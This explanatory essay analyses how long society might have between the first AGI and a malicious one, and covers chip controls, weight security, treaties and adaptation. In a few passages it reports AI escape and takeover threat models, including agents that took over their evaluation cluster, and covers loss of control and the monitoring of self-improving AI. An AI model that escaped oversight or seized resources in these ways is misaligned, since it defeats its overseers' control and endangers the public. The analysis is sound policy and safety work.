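# From the first AGI to the first malicious AGI: how scarce compute and open release set the time for defence

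## What the defence window is and what sets its length

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. A malicious AGI is one that acts to harm people, either because someone directs it to or because its own aims lead it to. The defence window is the period that may separate the first AGI from the first malicious one, during which people can prepare by repairing software, tightening security at laboratories or changing the law. Estimates of its length range from weeks to years.

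Part of the disagreement comes from how AI systems are built and copied. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, with or without the developer's consent, and a copy works as well as the original. Training compute is the computation the developer needs to build the model before anyone can use it. Inference compute is the computation needed to run the model, and every task and every copy requires more of it.

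Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, put the training compute of today's largest models at more than ten billion times that of the largest in 2010. They also explain that inference matters more than it used to because, since the autumn of 2024, developers have offered models that reason for longer before they respond. With more computing power, these models can do many tasks that they fail at low effort. A thief who has a model's full weights but few chips can therefore do much less with it than the developer can.

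### Where a malicious AGI could come from

The simplest origin of a malicious AGI is a hostile user who takes a capable model someone else has built and directs it to do harm, perhaps after removing its safeguards. The model doesn't need harmful aims of its own. The user needs access to the model and inference compute, but doesn't have to pay for training.

A malicious AGI could also come from a second developer who is hostile or careless. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) considers scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal thought this particularly likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, and if organisations cannot keep software secret for long. Most of these developers need not intend any harm, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI,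 worried about an unscrupulous one with an overwhelming amount of hardware. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, he argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and progress is very abrupt, publishing everything would make it easy for such a person to build the unsafe kind.

Finally, the first developer could lose control of its own system. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, compares this to the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation. He thinks the episode unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as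 obstacles or aim to take over fully.

Surveys of AI risk make similar distinctions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, separates mass harm by malicious people from harm by misaligned systems (systems whose aims differ from those their makers intended) and from plain system failure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists failure to control powerful AI separately from misuse by rogue actors. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Securing the model's weights keeps out a hostile user, but it offers little protection if the threat is the developer's own system, already running inside the company with broad permissions.

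### The window as a formula

Four events could put an AGI in the wrong hands or beyond anyone's control: others rebuild it, someone publishes its weights, someone steals its weights, or it escapes. The earliest of them closes the window:

$$W = \min(T_{\text{rebuild}},\ T_{\text{release}},\ T_{\text{theft}},\ T_{\text{escape}}) - T_{\text{AGI}}$$

Here $T_{\text{AGI}}$ is the date of the first AGI and $W$ is the length of the window. Suppose that, counting from that date, a second developer needs 24 months to rebuild the system, open release of the weights comes after 8 months, a thief would get them after 14, and the system never escapes. The window is then 8 months. If controls on chip exports slow the rebuilding to 36 months, the window is still 8 months. Better protection against theft would not lengthen it either, unless somebody also postponed the release. If the release never happened,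 the window would grow to 14 months, and delaying theft would then lengthen it further.

The formula is a simplification, and the real window could be longer or shorter than it predicts. The window could run past the earliest date because a second developer may turn out to be responsible, or because people who download published weights may take a while to cause serious harm with them. It could be shorter because a hostile user can sometimes work through the developer's own online service without holding the weights. The developer can watch for this and cut the user off, but a reader who doubts those safeguards can add a fifth date to the formula for this kind of misuse.

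Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses the same minimum in a model of when to release dangerous AI. An actor gains access through whichever route succeeds first. The routes include independent development, theft, leakage, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Commey treats the dates as random. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of succeeding in any month, the overall rate of gaining access is the sum of their rates.

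This changes the worked example quite a bit. Read 24, 8 and 14 months as averages instead of fixed dates, and the combined rate is

$$\frac{1}{24} + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{14} \approx 0.238 \text{ per month},$$

which gives an expected window of 4.2 months, about half the earlier figure. Any of the routes might come early, and only the earliest counts. Slower rebuilding now helps, though not by much: doubling its average to 48 months lifts the expected window to 4.6. The independence assumption is a strong one, as Commey acknowledges, since it rules out a common shock. A single spy inside the leading laboratory might carry off both the weights and the methods for rebuilding them.

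Commey's definition of access also requires more than possession. The window closes only when an actor can use an adequate substitute, which includes having the hardware to run it. If an AGI's published weights run only in a large data centre, the window stays open against a small group without one, but closes at once against a state that has one.

### The months of secrecy

Outsiders cannot prepare for a system they do not know exists, so the defence window for the rest of society is shorter by however long the developer keeps the first AGI secret.

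Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group, guessed in the AI Futures Project's 2025 *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a frontier capability typically exists for about 3 to 9 months before it is announced to the public. (The frontier is the most capable set of AI systems at a given date.) A 3-month delay would leave 5 months of the 8-month window, while a 9-month delay would leave none, because the public would first learn of the capability when the weights were published.

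The figure is a guess, and it describes ordinary product cycles. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep the system to themselves for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder and a government shutdown, and could meanwhile use the system to automate their own research. He also defines AGI more strictly than the definition above, as a system that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. A developer might announce a system that is only as good as skilled humans and then say nothing about its successor.

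Some preparation could still happen under secrecy. Kokotajlo predicts that company leaders would bring in the White House, so a small circle could begin work on defence. But he thinks only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the systems can be trusted, and the people who maintain hospital networks or power grids would not be among them. Secrecy also might not hold back a rival. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If the same happens with AGI, secrecy will deprive defenders of their months of warning and hardly delay rivals in rebuilding the system.

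Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which the public learns what the newest systems can do, outside scientists study them under monitoring, and terrorists still have no access to the weights. In the formula, this shortens the secret period without changing the release date. He used to think that such openness would bring the date of rebuilding forward by showing competitors what is possible. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can regardless, though he says he is not confident of it.

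### How much time defence needs

The time left after the secret period, $S$, must exceed the time defenders need, $D$, so the test is $W - S > D$. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related comparison between the time separating consequential changes in AI capability and the time needed to assess and respond to each one. The paper cautions that a mismatch does not by itself show that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold back deployment until better controls are ready. Failing the test means losing a margin of safety, but it does not necessarily lead to disaster.

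$D$ has no single value. Some software changes take days. At the other extreme, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the United States' new Columbia-class ballistic-missile submarine. Construction of the first boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If an AGI found a way to detect submarines, even a window of several years would close before shipyards could deliver a replacement.

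A long window can also give little protection if deployment is slow. Commey gives an example in which chosen defenders have a model to themselves for one year. They need two years on average to deploy protection, while the adversary needs three months on average to find a substitute. The chance that the defenders finish within the year and before the adversary finds a substitute is about 11 percent. Making the private period infinitely long would raise it only to 11.1 percent. These inputs are illustrative, not measured, but they show why the length of the window is a poor guide to how much protection anyone gets.

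### Evidence before anyone agrees that AGI exists

As of December 2026, there is no agreement that any AGI exists, so nobody can measure the window directly. Some people think it has already begun. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports responses from Australian specialists.

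The argument has continued with newer systems. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against a deliberately narrow standard, which was to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He concluded that it "almost" meets this standard, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. In late November Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived, in response to an announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician had worked on with Claude. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still cannot master driving, which a teenager learns in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes that neither AGI nor superintelligence has a universally agreed threshold.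 Musser (2026) similarly complains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of AGI has slipped since the term left the technical literature.

The available evidence is therefore indirect. It consists mostly of lags between current models, meaning how long a follower's system takes to match a capability after it first appears at the frontier. These lags are a reasonable proxy, since the same companies, chips and publication habits would probably shape the spread of AGI. They could mislead in two ways.

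AI may speed up AI research, which Christiano expects to bring much faster gains within a year or two. The effect on the window depends on who gets the speed-up. Suppose a leader is nine months from AGI and a follower is eighteen months from it, so that the follower's rebuilding would close the window nine months after the leader reaches AGI. If both work three times as fast, they arrive in three months and six, and the window shrinks to three months. If only the leader speeds up, it arrives in three months, the follower still takes eighteen, and the window grows to fifteen. Secrets may not last as long either. Pruet and colleagues point out that a good enough AI could in principle rediscover an algorithm without theft or spying.

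Governments may also step in. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that automated research could bring offensive capabilities before the defences against them, and that the faster progress could spur policy action. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, allows that laboratories or governments may slow or pause frontier development. A ban on publishing weights would delay open release. A pause that applied only to the leader would let followers catch up, and could leave a shorter window than no pause.

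### Four views and five questions

Supporters of nonproliferation, meaning control over chips, weights and access, expect that a few responsible developers could keep a head start of years. Others expect a short delay whatever governments do, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, and want society to use it to prepare. A more pessimistic group thinks the window will be too short to use, or that a safe AGI could not protect people even if it came first. Advocates of open release think defenders gain more than attackers from wide access, so holding models back may do more harm than good.

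They disagree on five questions of fact. How fast does a fixed capability, such as breaking into a given network, become cheap enough for small groups? Who holds the world's AI compute, and how much of it would a malicious AGI need? How, and how soon, do algorithms and weights leave the leading developer? How far behind the frontier are the followers? And how long does it take defenders to turn a warning, or a better model, into working protection?

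## The case for a head start of years

Supporters of nonproliferation think that scarce computing power could delay malicious AGI for years. If training an AGI and running it each take a large data centre, a terrorist group can't train one and can do little with stolen weights. A few governments and companies could then keep such systems to themselves while they repair software, improve protection against engineered diseases and learn how to make more powerful systems safe.

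Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is wary of restricting access to AI, but in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) he gives a reason why restrictions could work. If intelligence scales with compute, and responsible actors have far more compute than malicious ones, the responsible actors could gain an advantage in many areas where attackers would otherwise have it. Even imperfect controls on chips would be enough if they kept responsible actors far ahead in compute.

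### Controls modelled on nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes three kinds of control to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, which it calls rogue actors. The three are compute security, information security and safeguards on the AI systems themselves.

Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. Sellers would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check the records. A chip can also calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres from the delays of signals to known landmarks. That is enough to identify the country it is in, and the chip could switch itself off if it were in the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some smuggling to continue, but they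 want fewer working chips to reach rogue actors.

Information security protects a model's weights and the research ideas behind them. They deliberately set a modest standard for it, which is to keep out well-resourced terrorists and stop employees from leaking weights for ideological reasons. They consider security against a superpower implausible because it could take years to achieve and companies would have to remove many of their researchers. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They also think publication may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. They suggest an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

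The safeguards apply to people who use a developer's own service. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and verify the identity of researchers with a legitimate need for hazardous knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues also want extensive monitoring of any AI that does AI research, to guard against loss of control. Together, the controls address all four events that could end the defence window: rebuilding, release, theft and escape.

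This approach is modelled on the control of fissile material, and the comparison works best for chips. Like enriched uranium, chips are physical objects that only a few facilities can make and that inspectors can count. Quantity also matters for both. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. Chips are easier to control in one respect, since manufacturers can build the location checks into them. There is also a political precedent, as the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China to limit nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation rather than goodwill.

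But uranium enrichment is a narrow industry with visible plants, while the same chips can be used for chatbots and weapons research. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could tell military from civilian uses only by looking deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They would rather have a cartel of leading states and companies enforce standards that make military AI recognisable, such as distinct hardware or watermarks.

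The other weakness of the comparison is that the number of chips a builder needs keeps falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at anything like that rate. Helen Toner's objection to nonproliferation also starts from this decline in the compute needed.

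None of these controls would stop the United States or China from building dangerous AI themselves. To restrain them, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by spying and quietly corrupting the training, then by attacking cooling systems or power plants, and in the extreme by bombing data centres. They think the resulting stalemate could postpone superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and give rivals reason to accept inspections while it lasts. They do not mean it to last for decades.

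This kind of deterrence is hard to combine with guarding secrets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. A rival that can see in may also be able to steal the weights. A window of years would then require the rival to guard them as carefully as the developer did.

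### Agreements to halt or share the technology

In the same paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, prefers a global halt on frontier AI development and deployment that might last decades. Governments would first build what MIRI calls an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere. They could use it to deal with an emergency such as an escaped system, then to pause development and deployment for months or years, and finally to maintain a long moratorium while researchers work out how to proceed safely.

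Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, have drafted the treaty. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), a standard measure of training compute. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free. These limits are tight. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustains $10^{15}$ operations per second, a cheat with the permitted 16 would take about two years to reach the upper limit:

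$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 2 \text{ years}$$

Better algorithms would undo this arrangement fairly quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today will take $10^{22}$ in about 4.2 years, because $3^{4.2}$ is roughly 100, and anyone could then train it without permission. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

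The treaty would also need nearly every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

Unlike controls on chips and weights, a halt gives defenders time by postponing the first AGI, so they can prepare before the window opens. This works only if the halt begins early enough. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a system that could cause catastrophe, governments must control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. If AGI has already arrived, as some say, the treaty as drafted comes too late for its purpose.

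Another proposal would let the United States and China keep building such systems while jointly preventing everyone else from doing so. This asks less of the two governments than a halt, since neither gives up the technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a version year by year, called Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

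*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two sides could cooperate without trusting each other. They take joint control of new chips, then track down existing ones and move them to data centres both can inspect. Companies keep training models there, under a capability limit that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the most gifted humans and use those systems to work on safety. Other countries get access to the models and a share of the wealth, but no real vote.

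The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes that a cheating government trains military AI on the other 1.5 percent, and calculates that this covert project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement) and gain a decisive advantage. Few other figures support a window of many years. But the shortage of chips alone can't justify this one. The declared chips outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to one, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, four years of progress more than make up for that. The covert project could then train what all the declared chips could have trained at the start. For the estimate to hold, algorithms would have to improve more slowly under the Plan A deal, or the intelligence explosion would have to need far more compute than the hidden chips provide. Plan A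 also makes AI research public, so the covert project would get new algorithms too.

Even the deal's supporters do not expect it to last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026 after a suspension, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. It concludes that the two governments would need to finish what they want to do within a decade or two.

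Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Their analysis puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If that risk is the same every year, it is roughly 6 percent a year, and the agreement has a 27 percent chance of avoiding both outcomes for twenty years. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change that the policy needs. Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, complains that the plan explains at length how each government would see the other's chips but includes no procedures for making decisions.

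### Whether the leader pulls away

The window might also be long if the leading developer has AI that can do research, because the developer may then improve its systems faster than anyone else can improve theirs.

Suppose the leader's research runs at five times the normal speed during the last four months before it reaches AGI. In that time it makes $4 \times 5 = 20$ months of ordinary progress. A follower four calendar months behind now has the system the leader had when those months began. At the normal speed, the follower needs 20 months to reach AGI, so the four-month lag becomes a 20-month window. If the leader kept up its speed during that window, it would make another 100 months of ordinary progress, some of which it could put into defence.

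The result depends on only the leader having the speed-up, which is hard to guarantee. The follower now has roughly the AI that was accelerating the leader's research four months ago. It would reach AGI in four months if it gets the same fivefold speed-up, or in ten months if it gets a twofold one. In the four-month case, the leader is still 20 months of ordinary progress ahead when the follower reaches AGI, so it has a much stronger AI to defend with, but it has gained no extra calendar time before a second AGI exists.

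Chip controls would strengthen the leader's position here, because a follower with few chips could run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments.

A government could also use the lead to stop the follower. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls this a US National Project and traces the idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The government would bring AI development into one project, automate the research, and use the result to gain a military or economic advantage large enough to shut down competing projects abroad. To succeed, the project would have to keep a substantial lead, prevent sabotage and theft, control a rapidly self-improving AI, and then turn technical superiority into stable international control. MIRI considers this extremely dangerous and does not endorse it.

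How large the speed-up is today is partly an empirical question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. Progress in algorithms speeds up by itself, with no extra researchers or chips, when

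$$\varepsilon_{\text{ideas}} + \varepsilon_{\text{research}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}} > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{ideas}}$ is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. In most industries it is well below one, because the easy discoveries come first. For an explosion, the product of $\varepsilon_{\text{research}}$, the effect of AI capability on discovery, and $\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$, the effect of better algorithms on capability, has to make up the difference. So even AI that can do all the research might not produce an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

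Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They call this a rough calculation and see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out that it will reach 15 percent soon.

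If the estimate also holds between two laboratories with similar staff and chips, it gives a rough idea of how far a leader could pull away. At 9 percent per point, a leader five points ahead would be about 1.5 times as productive as its follower, since $1.09^5 \approx 1.54$. At 15 percent, it would be twice as productive. The fivefold advantage in the example would take a lead of almost 19 points at 9 percent and between 11 and 12 points at 15 percent. On these numbers, AI widens an existing lead, but not enough to turn a small lead into one of years.

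Current figures are a poor guide to what happens next, though. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the ratio of the first to the second is above one, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. A laboratory might cross this threshold before anyone sees faster progress, and progress can also be fast below it.

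A widening research lead also does not guarantee better protection. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising the code that trains a model, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A leader whose AI improved only in narrow capabilities could get far ahead on research benchmarks and still have little new to offer a hospital that needs to secure its network.

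### What a window of years needs

A window of years needs every route to a malicious AGI to stay shut, and this is more demanding than it sounds. In Commey's model of independent routes, an expected window of five years with four equally likely routes requires each one to take 20 years on average. The proposals differ in how they would achieve this, but most of them rely on the same assumptions:

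- Dangerous AI continues to need more chips than a small group can hide. Better algorithms must therefore arrive slowly, stay secret or work only in large data centres.
- No developer that reaches AGI publishes the weights, in the United States, China or anywhere else.
- Developers keep terrorists and disloyal employees away from the weights, and any state that steals them does the same.
- Followers don't get the leader's research speed-up, or else somebody stops them from using it.
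- The developers keep control of their own systems.
- Any agreement between governments outlasts elections, crises and quarrels over unrelated matters.

While a halt lasts, it doesn't need some of these assumptions, because there is no AGI to steal or lose control of. But it depends even more on the last one. The assumption about algorithms looks weakest to me in the plans that leave research unrestricted, because the historical trend contradicts it.

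### Who would hold the power

Barak worries most that such plans would leave the best AI under the control of very few people. Officials check governments today by refusing orders, leaking or resigning, which AI systems doing their work would not do. He wants the press, the courts, legislators and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too, so they can keep watch. He adds that a pause could entrench today's leading laboratories, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that had already tested a bomb. Checking compliance could concentrate power further, because a cheat might disguise training as inference and inspectors would need very intrusive access to detect it.

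Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. Under a halt, nobody would have a superintelligence. Shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse by the inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues argue instead that the threat of sabotage should stop any one state from gaining a monopoly.

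The reply is more convincing for a halt than for the other plans. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium under a halt but high under a US National Project. It also rates that risk as medium if companies are left largely alone, which conflicts with the claim that the present course is worse than a halt. An agreement between two states probably falls between a halt and a national project, since each state can check the other but the remaining countries have to accept what the two decide. The public research and wide access to models in Plan A are meant to reduce this problem, and Barak says these features pleasantly surprised him. He thinks a verified pause should remain an option, but for now he prefers restrictions that address specific, measurable risks.

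## The case for a short delay spent on adaptation

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner agrees with supporters of nonproliferation that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new disease. She also accepts that terrorists would try, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she doubts that anyone can indefinitely prevent such AI from spreading. She would delay the spread a little and use the time to prepare.

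### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's argument starts from two opposing trends. The best model in the world keeps getting more expensive to train, but once a developer has reached a given level of ability, matching it gets cheaper over time. She estimates that a capability often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

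Policies can therefore target either the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at any given date, or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Governments can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres, because few organisations can afford one. Misuse, however, depends on fixed capabilities. A terrorist who wants to engineer smallpox needs only a model good enough for that task, whether or not better ones exist.

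Toner extends the comparison with uranium by imagining that bombs needed less uranium every year, and that the uranium needed less enrichment. Inspectors could cope at first, but soil contains traces of uranium, so eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a podcast interview from the same year, she pictures the International Atomic Energy Agency inspecting a farmhouse. The controls would stop fewer bombs over time even as they intruded on more people. Permanent nonproliferation for AI would have the same problem. Export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, though they could limit how many organisations can assemble hundreds of thousands.

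There are two ways to resist this argument. One is to restrict research so that the cost stops falling, as the treaty drafted at MIRI would, but that makes the controls even more intrusive. The other is to argue that the frontier does matter for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and counts it as part of adaptation, since someone still has to use the better model to build defences.

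### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Each dangerous capability has its own buffer, so several could open and close before anyone builds an AGI. A buffer is only useful once defenders know what is coming, so its useful length is

$$B = T_{\text{wide}} - T_{\text{known}}.$$

Here $T_{\text{wide}}$ is the date when hostile users can easily get the capability, and $T_{\text{known}}$ is the date when defenders have a demonstration or a clear forecast of it.

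Developers can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide availability. Toner approves of the usual pattern, in which companies keep new frontier models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability earlier. AI companies run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. Toner judged from the results available in early 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

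Suppose a developer demonstrates a capability in January and hostile users can get it in September. Defenders then have a buffer of eight months. Holding back its spread for six more months would extend the buffer to 14 months, and so would a clear forecast six months before the demonstration. But someone could cut the delay short by rebuilding or stealing the capability, whereas the forecast helps however the capability spreads. If outsiders can make the forecast themselves, it also reduces the harm from a developer's secrecy. Forecasts can be wrong, though, and a hospital may be reluctant to spend money on a threat nobody has seen yet.

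Much of the preparation doesn't involve AI. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, fund vaccines that work against many pathogens, and plan how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack. Toner is not an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity and offers these only as rough suggestions.

She thinks people pay too much attention to whether the best model helps hackers or defenders more. That is part of the offence-defence balance, the effort an attack takes compared with the effort of preventing it. She worries more about whether the staff of a water treatment plant have tools they can use. Even if AI favours defence in the long run, a teenager can misuse a new model long before thousands of infrastructure operators have gone through their old code. She therefore expects a dangerous transition period, though not permanent danger.

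### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide how to use the delay. It follows a harmful capability through five stages: someone develops it, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI policy deals with the first two stages. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the wider effects.

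Terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, for example. This harm is familiar, because hackers working for states have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities without AI.

- **Avoid:** governments agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and get better at detecting intruders before they strike.
- **Defend:** grid operators use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and warn each other about attacks.
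- **Remedy:** hospitals keep backup power, engineers practise restarting the grid, and governments compensate people who suffer losses.

If terrorists attempt $N$ attacks, each succeeds with probability $p$, and a successful attack causes an average loss $L$, the expected harm is $N \times p \times L$. Avoidance lowers $N$, defence lowers $p$ and remedies lower $L$. If each measure only halves its factor, the three together cut the expected harm to an eighth.

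Adaptation is less reassuring when one successful attack would be a catastrophe. With 100 independent attempts and a 2 percent chance of success each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent. Defences that halve the success rate of each attempt still leave a chance of about 63 percent that at least one succeeds. Against engineered diseases in particular, society would need to prevent most attempts or contain an outbreak after it starts.

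Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Some adaptation happens by itself, but it usually takes planning. They point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A buffer of months would allow very few rounds of the cycle, which is another reason to start from forecasts.

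### Giving defenders the model first

In 2026 developers began to use the buffer deliberately, by giving trusted defenders a model first and releasing it to others later or in a weaker form. Policy researchers call this managed access. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their own code. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares this approach to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone.

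*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) explains why defenders might need the head start. A defender has to write and test a repair, while an attacker only has to write an exploit. Suppose a company needs 10 days to find a flaw, 5 to write a repair and 25 to test and install it. An attacker needs 10 days to find the same flaw and 5 to write an exploit. If AI makes finding and writing ten times faster but doesn't speed up testing and installation, the attacker's time falls from 15 days to 1.5, and the company's falls only from 40 to 26.5. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker is ready 25 days before the company.

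Before AI, the difference was also 25 days. But researchers who found a flaw often reported it privately to the company first, which gave the company time to respond. A simultaneous release gives defenders no such warning, so the developer has to give them a head start. In the paper's game-theoretic model, early release to defenders is the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulated cases, though the inputs are based partly on estimates obtained using language models.

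Proposals differ on how widely to share AI capabilities. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends open access for low-risk capabilities, controlled distribution for medium-risk ones, and access only for selected defenders when the risk is high. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues against limiting powerful models to very few partners, because attackers will not wait and the capabilities will almost certainly spread. It proposes "controlled acceleration", in which many defenders get access and the more powerful tools come with stricter vetting and monitoring. However, Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI's strongest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a small number of approved customers in November.

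Access alone doesn't protect defenders. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, note that hospitals and utilities run their systems all day and often can't install every patch. Finding flaws faster could make them less safe if attackers learn of the flaws too. Cost is another obstacle, since Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install the tools. They warn that without that work, the end of a buffer could resemble the end of China's zero-Covid policy, which was followed by a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had taken effective vaccines.

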